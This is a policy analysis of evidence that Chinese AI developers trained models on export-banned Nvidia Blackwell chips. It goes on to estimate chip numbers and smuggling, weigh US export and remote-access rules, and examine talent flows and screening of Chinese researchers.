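The only alternative DePue found is the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. It has 304 units, and he produced the same patterns by leaving only 148 or 152 of them switched on. He could rule this out for V4-Flash because the two companies' chips sometimes round a calculation differently. Of 377 surviving values where they disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. For the other five models, the AMD explanation would require a developer to have switched off about half of each chip's units for no obvious reason. It would also raise a similar export-control concern, since the United States restricts exports of that AMD hardware to China too, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

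### From starting values to training

A developer could generate the starting values on one kind of chip and train the model on another. DePue therefore says his findings support the conclusion that Blackwells were used for training but do not prove it.

The best support for that conclusion is a check he made on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware. The method matched the disclosure every time, Mahadik (2026) reports in The Indian Express. This tests the whole inference, including the assumption that developers initialise a model on the kind of chip they train it on. However, a method that failed in one case in 40 would still get all 24 right more than half the time, and developers that hide their hardware may behave differently from those that disclose it. Still, a company that wanted to hide its Blackwells is unlikely to have initialised a model on them and then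 trained it on other chips.

Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3, so the six models represent at most five large training runs. Its K2.7-Code model has mostly Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

Outside checks were limited when the study came out. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified his results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the developers he studied. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, no outside team had repeated all the tests on physical chips by 14 November. The public code lacked the data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. The V4-Flash result should be easy to check, since the weights are public and anyone can rent a B300.

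The findings also fit earlier claims by officials and journalists. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. Kimi K3 has the 152-unit pattern that a GB300 would leave, not the 148-unit pattern of a B200 or B300.

The earlier claims about DeepSeek concern smuggling. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company had obtained about 2,000 Blackwells. According to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), data centres in countries that could legally buy the chips installed them and passed an inspection by the server suppliers. The sources said the servers were then dismantled and shipped to China. The official who spoke to Reuters in February thought DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia.

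DePue's method can't confirm any of this. A chip leaves the same pattern in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia, and the pattern doesn't reveal who owned the chip or had a licence for it. When the study appeared, Chinese companies could often rent Blackwells abroad legally, so the study doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

The method may also stop working soon. The same official predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips from its model. V4-Flash and V4-Pro still had them, but DePue found no such pattern in the later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have hidden the pattern, changed its software or used other chips. Now that the method is public, a developer can defeat it by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor.

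### How many chips Chinese developers have

The pattern in the weights doesn't show how many chips a developer used. DePue estimated this separately, from the size of each model and the amount of training data:

chips = total computation / (speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × training time)

DePue assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. At 20%, it would have needed 1,750 to 2,600. DePue's own wider range for the model is 250 to 4,500.

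DePue's estimates for most of the runs fall between 500 and 3,000 chips, but published accounts of them differ. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* gives 4,500 for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and a total of about 12,000 for all five runs. The Vanguard notes that DePue and his colleagues are not confident in the counts. At his assumed price of $70,000 per chip, 3,000 chips would cost $210 million.

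These numbers are small compared with the estimated supply of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100, so even the high figure of 12,000 Blackwells equals about 27,000 H100s. That is 4% of the central estimate and less than a tenth of the low end of the interval.

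Other estimates measure different parts of the supply, so they can't be added together.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing power physically smuggled into China | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Mahadik | Restricted Nvidia hardware in China | Not given | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or up to 1.5 million chips |
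| Epoch AI, cited by Mahadik | Nvidia AI chips imported into Malaysia | 2024 and 2025 | Over 275,000 |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Mahadik | Blackwells in Malaysia for ByteDance's use | Not given | 36,000, costing over $2.5 billion |
| Reuters, cited by Fakti.bg | Chinese projects linked to restricted Nvidia chips | Published November 2026 | Over $3.2 billion |

The estimate from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, probably overstates the number of chips. It is based on one kilowatt per chip, but Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, almost 1.3 per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power fewer than 1.2 million chips. Reuters found its projects in more than 150 procurement notices, contracts, investment plans and company documents, which show what Chinese buyers wanted but not necessarily what they received.

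Some press accounts, including Mahadik's, attribute to Epoch AI an estimate of about two million smuggled chips. That is above the top of the interval Epoch AI published. Epoch AI's central estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but each estimate lies within the others' intervals.

Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that Epoch AI found trade figures from April 2024 to June 2025 consistent with smugglers moving over $3 billion worth of advanced chips through Malaysia. Consistency is a fairly weak standard, since customs records show goods crossing borders but not who finally used them.

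Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which 80,000 Hours considers their largest source of American computing power. Rented chips don't have to pass through Chinese customs, so investigators who look only for smuggled hardware will miss them.

For frontier training, the number of chips one developer can use together matters more than the national total, as CSIS argues. If 50 buyers shared 660,000 H100-equivalents equally, each would have about 13,000. At 4,500 Blackwells, Kimi K3 alone would have occupied more than three-quarters of that share for months. If two or three developers held the same stock, each would have plenty left for experiments and for serving customers.

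This also limits what better enforcement can achieve. If the government had stopped 90% of the estimated smuggling, the remaining 66,000 H100-equivalents would still have been more than enough for all five training runs, provided the right companies got them. Controls are therefore unlikely to prevent a determined Chinese company from training one strong model, but they can reduce how many experiments it runs beforehand and how many customers it serves afterwards.

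### What American rules allow

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, though its Blackwell chips remain banned. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory, which is especially useful for running large models. The US government takes 25% of the revenue. According to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, shipments must take a roundabout route so the government can collect this money as a tariff.

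White House officials hoped the sales would slow Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a plan to keep approved buyers on Nvidia's software, with chips about 18 months behind the best. Officials expected the volume to be too low to threaten American cloud companies, but they had not announced a limit.

Beijing has some control over whether this works. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Albergotti he was confident Nvidia would sell a lot of chips to China. But according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips.

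#### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese companies can also buy or rent chips outside China. In 2023, Washington tightened its rules to stop them from ordering advanced chips through overseas affiliates, but a gap evidently remained. In June 2026, ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, with former State Department and White House official Chris McGuire as guest, discussed a loophole for overseas subsidiaries and a patch that the government had issued on a Sunday. The patch appears to be Commerce Department guidance dated Sunday 31 May, under which licence requirements can apply to a buyer anywhere if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. ChinaTalk describes another gap, involving foundries (factories that make chips for other companies), as "still wide open".

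Renting remained the easier option. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies chips at home but let them do whatever they liked with the same chips in Malaysia. American companies could also take part in the rental trade. Tom's Hardware cites a recent deal between Tencent and the American cloud company Oracle.

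BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, four days after DePue's study. A data centre now needs a licence to rent Chinese clients more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers and scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. A data centre would reach it with only about 330 B200s.

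The threshold is low enough to cover a frontier training run. Even 500 Blackwells, the low end of DePue's usual range, exceed it, though 250, the low end of his range for V4-Flash, would not. The rule also extends to five more countries. Officials review licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban, and they can approve a rental, perhaps as a concession in talks with Beijing.

Chinese developers can still get around the rule by renting smaller amounts of computing power from many data centres. This works badly for a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It works better for experiments, generating training data and serving customers, which can be divided into separate jobs. Developers can also rent through front companies, so enforcement depends on data centres identifying their actual customers. The rule does not affect chips already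 smuggled into China, and the H200 remains available for sale.

#### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to find out where chips end up. It became a major supplier of Nvidia computing power in South-East Asia, and the American and Singaporean governments have investigated it. According to Fernholz, Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that another company, linked to former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, had helped smuggle banned Nvidia chips to a data centre in Shanghai.

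*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the model was trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and that its full training took 2.788 million GPU hours. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the US export controls of October 2022, and it could be sold to China until the controls were tightened in October 2023. The reported training run therefore used a type of chip that the first controls allowed. The GPU hours exclude earlier research and experiments, so they don't show how much computing power DeepSeek used in total to develop the model.

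More importantly for enforcement, Mahadik cites reports that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed failed to identify suspicious buyers and that Nvidia officials intervened in it. Nvidia has previously rejected reports of smuggling as "far-fetched". If the new allegations are true, the government relied too heavily on a company that profits from chip sales. BIS has a small staff, so it will probably keep needing information from chipmakers and data centres, but it could check that information against customs records or inspect the chips itself.

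### Do better Chinese models mean the controls failed?

Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the American frontier through four years of export controls. Some people conclude that the controls failed. Others point out that the Chinese models were built with American chips, and conclude that effective controls would set Chinese developers back.

The first conclusion is right about enforcement. Washington barred Blackwells from China, and DePue's evidence makes it very likely that four leading Chinese developers used them anyway. But this doesn't show that the developers could have done as well without them, or how many they would have bought if Nvidia had been free to sell them. A company that has to smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries probably gets fewer and pays more for each. A fair test would compare Chinese models with the ones the same companies would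 have built in an open market, but nobody can observe those.

The second conclusion also has a weakness, because developers use the best chip they can get, so Moonshot's use of Blackwells doesn't mean that it needed them. The best available comparison is with Chinese developers that apparently didn't use them. Mahadik lists Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun as companies whose models matched Hopper in DePue's study. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores only 1.8 points below Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is well within the margin of error, and equals less than two months of progress at Moonshot's usual pace of 13.8 points a year.

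If GLM-5.3 also started on Hopper chips, as Z.ai's other models apparently did, a strong Chinese developer can do nearly as well without Blackwells. The companies may differ in talent, data or the number of chips they own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chip type. But it suggests that barring only the newest generation won't slow China much. A developer can often replace one B200 with two or three H200s, though they take more electricity and space. If Chinese companies bought 100,000 H200s, they would gain the rated speed of 44,000 B200s, more than three times as many as DePue's five training runs may have used.

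But Hopper chips are also American, so a control that reduced the total supply of American chips, by any route, would have a larger effect than a ban on Blackwells. In the earlier example, halving China's compute added about three months to the lead, while removing a fifth of it added one month.

Early reactions to the November rule suggest that many people in the Chinese industry expect it to matter. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, published a widely read essay called "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" that was later taken down. He told AFP that the new limits and the American crackdown on distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expected acute pressure on large-model training and data centre construction.

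These are forecasts made within days of a frightening announcement. Even so, they suggest that Chinese companies depended on renting American chips and feared losing access to them. They are hard to reconcile with the view that the previous controls failed because American chips don't matter.

Chip controls may have little effect on the rest of the Chinese economy. They can delay the next Kimi model, but they do little to stop companies from using the current one. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that very few companies building AI applications train their own models, and that the few that do don't need the most powerful chips. Lohn warns against assuming that China shares the American fixation on frontier models. He says even major American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers, and that cheap Chinese models undercut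 American services.

### Does scarcity make China stronger?

Critics argue that export controls force Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and to build their own. DeepSeek's work gives some support to the claim about efficiency, but Epoch AI doubts it, and DePue's study gives another reason for doubt. DeepSeek, the standard example of a company that learned to work with limited chips, apparently moved to Blackwell chips when it could. Efficient methods make each chip more valuable, so developers that use these methods still want more chips.

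The argument that export controls help Chinese chipmakers is harder to dismiss. An Nvidia spokesman told Albergotti that the controls had only helped the company's foreign competitors. Zhang of iiMedia thinks the latest restrictions could speed up the adoption of domestic chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese AI developers will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. Mahadik reports that Huawei is working with DeepSeek on a new generation of AI chips for the first quarter of 2027.

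The usual reply is that China would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway, because it was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls. Beijing set up its national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015, seven years before the first broad chip controls.

This is evidence against the claim that Washington created China's ambition to make its own chips, but US controls could still have strengthened that ambition. Even when a state plan provides money and targets, private companies can keep buying foreign products because they work better. Tencent had little commercial reason to adopt an inferior chip as long as it could get Nvidia's. The controls gave it a reason to switch, and a large customer can help Huawei improve by reporting faults and adapting its own software.

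To make more chips, Chinese chipmakers need not only customers but also advanced factories, foreign chipmaking machines and fast memory, which the United States and its allies also restrict. Allen told Albergotti that "Huawei chips are lousy" because of export controls. The first Trump administration had stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, from making advanced chips for Huawei. Allen and the Nvidia spokesman may both be partly right, since a policy can raise demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to manufacture.

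Which effect is larger depends on what limits production. Suppose Huawei can make 100,000 chips a year and Chinese companies want the equivalent of 300,000. If Nvidia then sells them the equivalent of another 100,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes and China's supply doubles. Suppose instead that Huawei could make 300,000, enough to meet all the demand. The same Nvidia sales would then take a third of Huawei's sales and add nothing to China's total.

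The White House's case for selling H200s is persuasive only if the second description is more accurate. But Chinese developers are worried, and they are willing to smuggle chips and rent them abroad, which suggests that the first is more accurate, at least for chips good enough to train on. Chip controls therefore work best together with limits on chipmaking machines, which make it harder for Huawei to meet the demand that the chip controls create.

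Chinese chips are already useful for some AI work. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely for the first and largest stage of training. Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 language model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips that aren't GPUs. These are the companies' own claims, and they don't show how much slower or more expensive the work was.

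Chinese chips can weaken export controls before they match Nvidia's, because even chips that are poor for training can take over other work. If a company uses half its Nvidia chips to serve customers and moves that work to Huawei chips, it doubles the number of Nvidia chips available for research and training new models.

Beijing also seems willing to accept some scarcity for the sake of its chip industry. According to Albergotti, the Communist Party signalled in December 2025 that it might limit purchases of the H200. White House officials took this as evidence that imports would reduce the incentive to build a Chinese alternative. They may be right, but if Beijing agrees, it can refuse the chips, and then Washington can't keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia by offering to sell.

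## What career data show about talent policy

Beijing can block American chips more easily than it can control the people who know how to use them. Many Chinese AI researchers have studied or worked in the United States. Most of them stayed, and a few went home to run leading Chinese AI companies. The United States can try to attract more of these researchers, or it can screen them more strictly so that those who return take less know-how with them. Career records help with this choice because they show how often researchers return.

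### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched for the career histories of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found histories for 201 of them using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that records authors' institutions. Their Hoover Institution update, published in June 2026, added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

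| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Entire recorded career in China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

Most of the American stays were short. In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American affiliations had spent only one year in the United States. Nine had spent five years or more, and three of those nine still had an American affiliation. The update counted 13 people with long stays, most of whom had also gone back. The length of a stay didn't predict whether someone remained in the United States.

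The Hoover Institution update concludes that the United States has two problems: it trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never come. The data support the second conclusion much better than the first, because a sample of people who work for a Chinese company can't measure how many Chinese researchers the United States keeps. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay and 100 return to China. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, recruits from the 100, so a study of the company's researchers would find that nearly all of those trained in America had gone home. It would find the same if 900 had returned and 100 had stayed.

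Some of the recorded careers are also hard to believe. According to Zegart and Johnston, the current employers of DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and their past institutions include Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas. Their data also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, though he studied at Zhejiang University and built his companies in China. OpenAlex has probably merged some DeepSeek engineers' records with those of other scientists, since many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

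The update contains another hint of this in its figures on the people who appear on every paper. Both editions count 31 of them, so they must be the same people. The 2025 edition lists 14 of the 28 with known histories as having spent their whole careers in China, while the 2026 edition lists only ten of the 31. Four of them are unlikely to have taken foreign posts in 14 months while still writing DeepSeek's papers, so the drop is probably due to changes in the records rather than in their careers.

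Mistaken identity mostly adds foreign experience that people never had, so correcting it would raise the share of wholly Chinese careers above 55%. Missing records can have the opposite effect, because a master's student who published nothing in California has no record there. The V3 paper's 197 authors also include 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff, who don't do research. Still, CSIS also found that DeepSeek's technical team had trained almost entirely in China, and none of these errors is likely to be large enough to reverse that finding.

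### Who stayed in the United States

A Paulson Institute study randomly selected 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019 and recorded the careers of their 675 authors. Of these authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked up where those 100 were in 2025 to measure how many had stayed in the United States.

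Of the 100 people in the sample, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Among those at American institutions, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. With a sample of this size, the true share returning to China could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. Ten returns in six years is less than 2% a year.

Older figures are similar. The National Science Foundation (NSF) found that 83% of Chinese science and engineering PhDs who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, had earlier estimated that 91% of Chinese AI PhDs were still there five years after graduating.

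The ten who went to China were unusually influential, however. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot developed Kimi K3, so counting him as one departure in 100 understates his importance.

If the United States had refused entry to all 100, it would have prevented ten returns and lost 87 long-term researchers. The refusal would have helped the United States only if the average returnee did more than 8.7 times as much harm as the average researcher who stayed did good. Even this calculation overstates the benefit of a ban, because a rejected applicant of Yang's ability would have studied somewhere else and could still have founded Moonshot.

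#### Fewer arrivals

The United States is better at keeping Chinese researchers than at attracting new ones. In the NeurIPS 2019 sample, 29% of authors had first degrees from Chinese universities, and 56% of those worked or studied at American institutions. At NeurIPS 2022, nearly half of the authors were of Chinese origin, and the American share of all authors had fallen from 59% to 42%. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

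These shares imply that Chinese-origin researchers in the United States made up roughly 16% of the whole sample in both 2019 (0.29 × 0.56) and 2022 (0.42 × 0.38). But the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers who were in the United States fell from 56% to 38%, because almost all the growth in Chinese talent stayed in China or went to other countries.

More recent figures suggest a steep fall in arrivals from all countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. On these figures, for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the latest year, so nearly half of the decline came in a single year.

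Such an abrupt change would be surprising because people plan their careers years ahead, and slow updates to the records may explain some of it.

The count is also a poor measure of how many people leave China for the United States, because it comes from Zeki Data, a company that, according to ThePrint, tracks researchers outside China. Zeki's 2025 report put arrivals and departures of top AI talent in the United States at "break even", according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, but Fortune (2026), citing the Stanford data, reports that more researchers still enter the country than leave.

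### What a career record leaves out

An affiliation shows where someone worked but not what they learned there. Much of an engineer's value is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and find hard to write down. Someone who has watched a training run fail on thousands of chips may recognise the early signs next time. They also remember which promising ideas didn't work.

Publication databases miss most of this. Leading American companies now publish little, so an engineer who spent three years training unreleased models at one of them can look less experienced than a student with four papers. Internships and conversations with former colleagues often leave no record. Basic data are often missing too. In OpenAlex, which Stanford HAI also uses, 39% of AI publications from 2024 had no known country.

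The samples are also old or narrow. The people Sheehan and Zhuang followed had papers at a conference in 2019, before the current generation of language models, and many are now professors. Their low rate of return may not hold for a 26-year-old who joined an AI company last year and has an offer to lead a team at a Chinese competitor.

### The gain and the leak from one hire

When an American company hires a researcher from China, the United States gains that person's work and China loses it. If the researcher later returns, the know-how acquired in America goes along. A researcher who never leaves America can also pass on secrets, for money or under pressure. The value of a hire to the United States is roughly

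net value = (value of a year's work × years) − (probability of return or disclosure × harm)

The numbers below are invented, and their unit is one year of a graduate student's research. Strict vetting is assumed to cut the probability of a leak by 60%, but also to reduce the amount of research done by 10%, because it causes delays and some good candidates go elsewhere.

| | Graduate student | Company researcher | Researcher with the most sensitive methods |
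|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work | 1 × 10 years = 10 | 3 × 8 years = 24 | 5 × 6 years = 30 |
| Probability of return or disclosure | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Harm if it happens | 5 | 30 | 400 |
| Expected harm | 0.8 | 3.6 | 40 |
| Net value without strict vetting | 9.3 | 20.4 | −10 |
| Net value with strict vetting | 8.7 | 20.2 | 11 |

The student is the most likely to leave but has little to take, so strict vetting does more harm than good. For the company researcher, it makes almost no difference. For the person with access to the most sensitive methods, strict vetting turns a net loss into a net gain, even though this person is the least likely of the three to leak anything. The harm from a leak varies far more between jobs than the probability of one, which is a reason to base screening on access.

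The formula leaves out China's loss. If the third researcher would have contributed half as much to Chinese AI by staying in China, hiring them is worth another 15 to the United States, and the net value without vetting rises from −10 to 5. This extra value doesn't apply to a researcher who would otherwise have worked outside China, in London for example, because China loses nothing when the United States hires them.

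The harm also shrinks with time, because Chinese developers may have found a method themselves before a researcher brings it back to China. Tacit knowledge keeps its value longer. A company can reduce the harm by moving people off sensitive work before they leave, or by paying them not to work for some months, as trading firms do. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, doesn't let employers enforce ordinary non-compete clauses.

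#### Theft, invention and the value of a visa

People who disagree about why Chinese models improve will put different numbers into this formula. Someone who thinks China mainly copies will assign a large harm to every departure, while someone who thinks Chinese researchers would soon reinvent the method might put the harm from the third researcher at 40 instead of 400. With that lower figure, strict vetting reduces the net value from 26 to 25.4, so it would no longer be worthwhile even for the most sensitive job.

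Recruiting Chinese researchers also looks more valuable if Chinese labs are making their own discoveries. Aschenbrenner's fear of leaks supports restricting access to labs and checking employees' backgrounds, whereas the Hoover data on DeepSeek's home-grown staff are a reason to offer jobs to researchers in Hangzhou.

The other explanations matter less for this choice. If progress comes from published methods, a returning researcher takes home fewer secrets, though experience in applying the methods still counts. Distillation happens through customer accounts, so a visa rule hardly affects it. A chip shortage in China helps American companies recruit ambitious researchers, because these companies can offer more computing power for experiments, so export controls and recruitment support each other.

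### American visas and research money

American policy has mostly become more restrictive since 2025. In September 2025, President Trump put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. He set it for 12 months, with the option of an extension. Government guidance applied the fee to workers hired from abroad and exempted most foreign graduates who switch to an H-1B from inside the country.

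The fee therefore doesn't apply to a Chinese student who finishes a doctorate at Stanford, but it does apply to an engineer already working in Hangzhou, whom an American policy aimed at independent invention would try to recruit. OpenAI could easily afford the fee for a senior researcher, but a university laboratory or a small company often couldn't. Well-known researchers can avoid it by applying for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability.

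Chinese students face other obstacles. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support the military's use of civilian technology. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields", and three months later Trump spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. A student choosing where to do a five- or six-year doctorate has to guess whether American policy in 2030 will match Rubio's statement or Trump's.

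Chinese enrolment had been falling for years by then. It peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon (2026), *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less militarised foreign policy. Simon's breakdown by field for 2024–25 adds up to about 266,000, a drop of more than a quarter, with about 63,000 students in mathematics and computer science. The pandemic, better Chinese universities and visa trouble all contributed to the decline, but enrolment totals can't show how much each mattered.

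Research funding affects how many doctoral students a university can support. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress preserved most of the funding. *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* (Cobb, 2026) reports that all 22 members of the foundation's governing board were dismissed in April 2026. The board's figures show that China overtook the United States in total research and development in 2024, before any of these measures.

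Uncertainty about student visas and research jobs, along with better opportunities elsewhere, is a more plausible cause of the collapse in arrivals than the visa fee. The uncertainty started before the fee, which took effect in late September 2025 and so could have affected arrivals only in the last few months of that year.

### Chinese recruitment and travel limits

China has been trying to bring researchers home since at least 2008, when it launched the Thousand Talents Plan. Reuters reported in 2023 that a less publicised successor, Qiming, offered signing bonuses of three million to five million yuan, then about $420,000 to $700,000. According to the Quincy Institute, China has also announced talent hubs in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and a new K visa that makes it easier for foreigners to start a business or join a research institution.

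China's K visa could attract Indian or European graduates who find American immigration rules too uncertain, as well as people born in China who gave up their Chinese citizenship when they became Americans. It makes no difference to Chinese citizens, who can return without a visa.

How well recruitment works for frontier AI is less clear. The Quincy brief lists 19 scientists who left North America for China in 2024 and 2025. Most are mathematicians, chemists, biologists and engineers, and the brief describes only one as working on AI. A prominent chemist's return may be evidence about American universities, but it doesn't help companies like DeepSeek train models.

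Beijing also tries to stop its own experts from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Neither measure was a published rule, so outsiders can't easily tell whom they cover or whether they have changed.

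If such limits hold, a generous American visa comes too late for a DeepSeek engineer who already has important knowledge. The United States would have to recruit people earlier, as students or young researchers, the stage at which its visa policy is most erratic. The limits also have a downside for China, since a graduate who wants an international career may hesitate to take a job that requires handing over a passport.

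### Does restriction hurt the United States more?

Simon argues that American research depends on foreign talent in a way that Chinese research doesn't. By his estimate, Chinese students make up around 30% of graduate enrolment in engineering and computer science. They run experiments, write code and teach undergraduates, and most stay in the United States after graduating. If the United States turns them away, its laboratories shrink and China keeps people it would otherwise have lost. Restrictions also give Beijing a stronger reason to build up its own universities and leave Americans with less insight into Chinese research.

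Zegart and Johnston are more worried than Simon about American training flowing to China, but they view broad visa limits similarly. According to a Hoover Institution summary of their work, restrictions on Chinese students could speed up talent development in China and reduce American influence.

The argument is strong for doctoral students and weaker for AI companies. Simon's figures cover all of science and engineering, but most frontier models come from companies, where a few hundred people may matter more than tens of thousands of students. He also says little about whether other applicants would replace rejected Chinese students. If an Indian or Canadian applicant of similar ability does, his totals greatly overstate the American laboratory's loss. But Chinese universities produce so many of the world's top AI researchers that equally good replacements would be hard to find in large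 numbers.

#### The case for tighter screening

Most Chinese researchers stay, but supporters of screening can still worry about the few who leave. The ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample included founders and senior executives. The Washington Times (2025) describes a survey of Chinese AI leaders with American training or work experience, none of whom the United States had sanctioned. They included the head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who once worked for Facebook.

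That history shows that American experience helps careers in China. It doesn't show that anyone took secrets, and sanctioning people for having studied in the United States would punish something legal. A better argument for screening is the future risk to unpublished methods that employees of AI companies now know. Chinese law requires citizens to assist intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives in China, so an honest employee with parents there could face a demand for those methods that a colleague with no ties to China would not.

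Companies can address that risk by asking employees about pressure and conflicts of interest during screening, and by giving them a safe way to report being approached. This would be more useful than a rule based on citizenship, because employees who expect the company to treat them as suspects are less likely to report that someone has threatened their family.

#### What the China Initiative found

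The Justice Department tried a broader approach with the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to February 2022 and aimed to counter economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88% of whom were of Chinese ancestry, according to the Quincy Institute. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or intellectual property theft. By 2021, about a third of the cases had ended in convictions.

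The 88% figure doesn't measure how risky people of Chinese ancestry are, because prosecutors were looking for links to China and so found defendants who had them. Many of the charges also concerned undisclosed funding or jobs rather than stolen technology. The programme's poor record doesn't prove that AI companies face little risk from insiders either, because the programme focused heavily on universities, where most research is meant for publication.

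The programme did cause harm. In a survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The programme was meant to protect American research, but it apparently contributed to some researchers leaving for China. The Quincy brief cites Stanford research that found that departures of China-born scientists rose by about 75% after 2018, with two-thirds of them going to China. A rise of that size is compatible with the high stay rates in AI, because a yearly departure rate of 1% would become only 1.75%.

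#### Screening by access

Nationality is a poor test of security risk even if the two are statistically related. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them Chinese nationals, and that two of the 1,000, one Chinese and one not, would leak a secret if they had the chance. A Chinese researcher is four times as likely as any other to be a leaker (one in 200 against one in 800). Yet if the company dismissed all 200, it would lose 199 honest researchers and still employ one of the two leakers.

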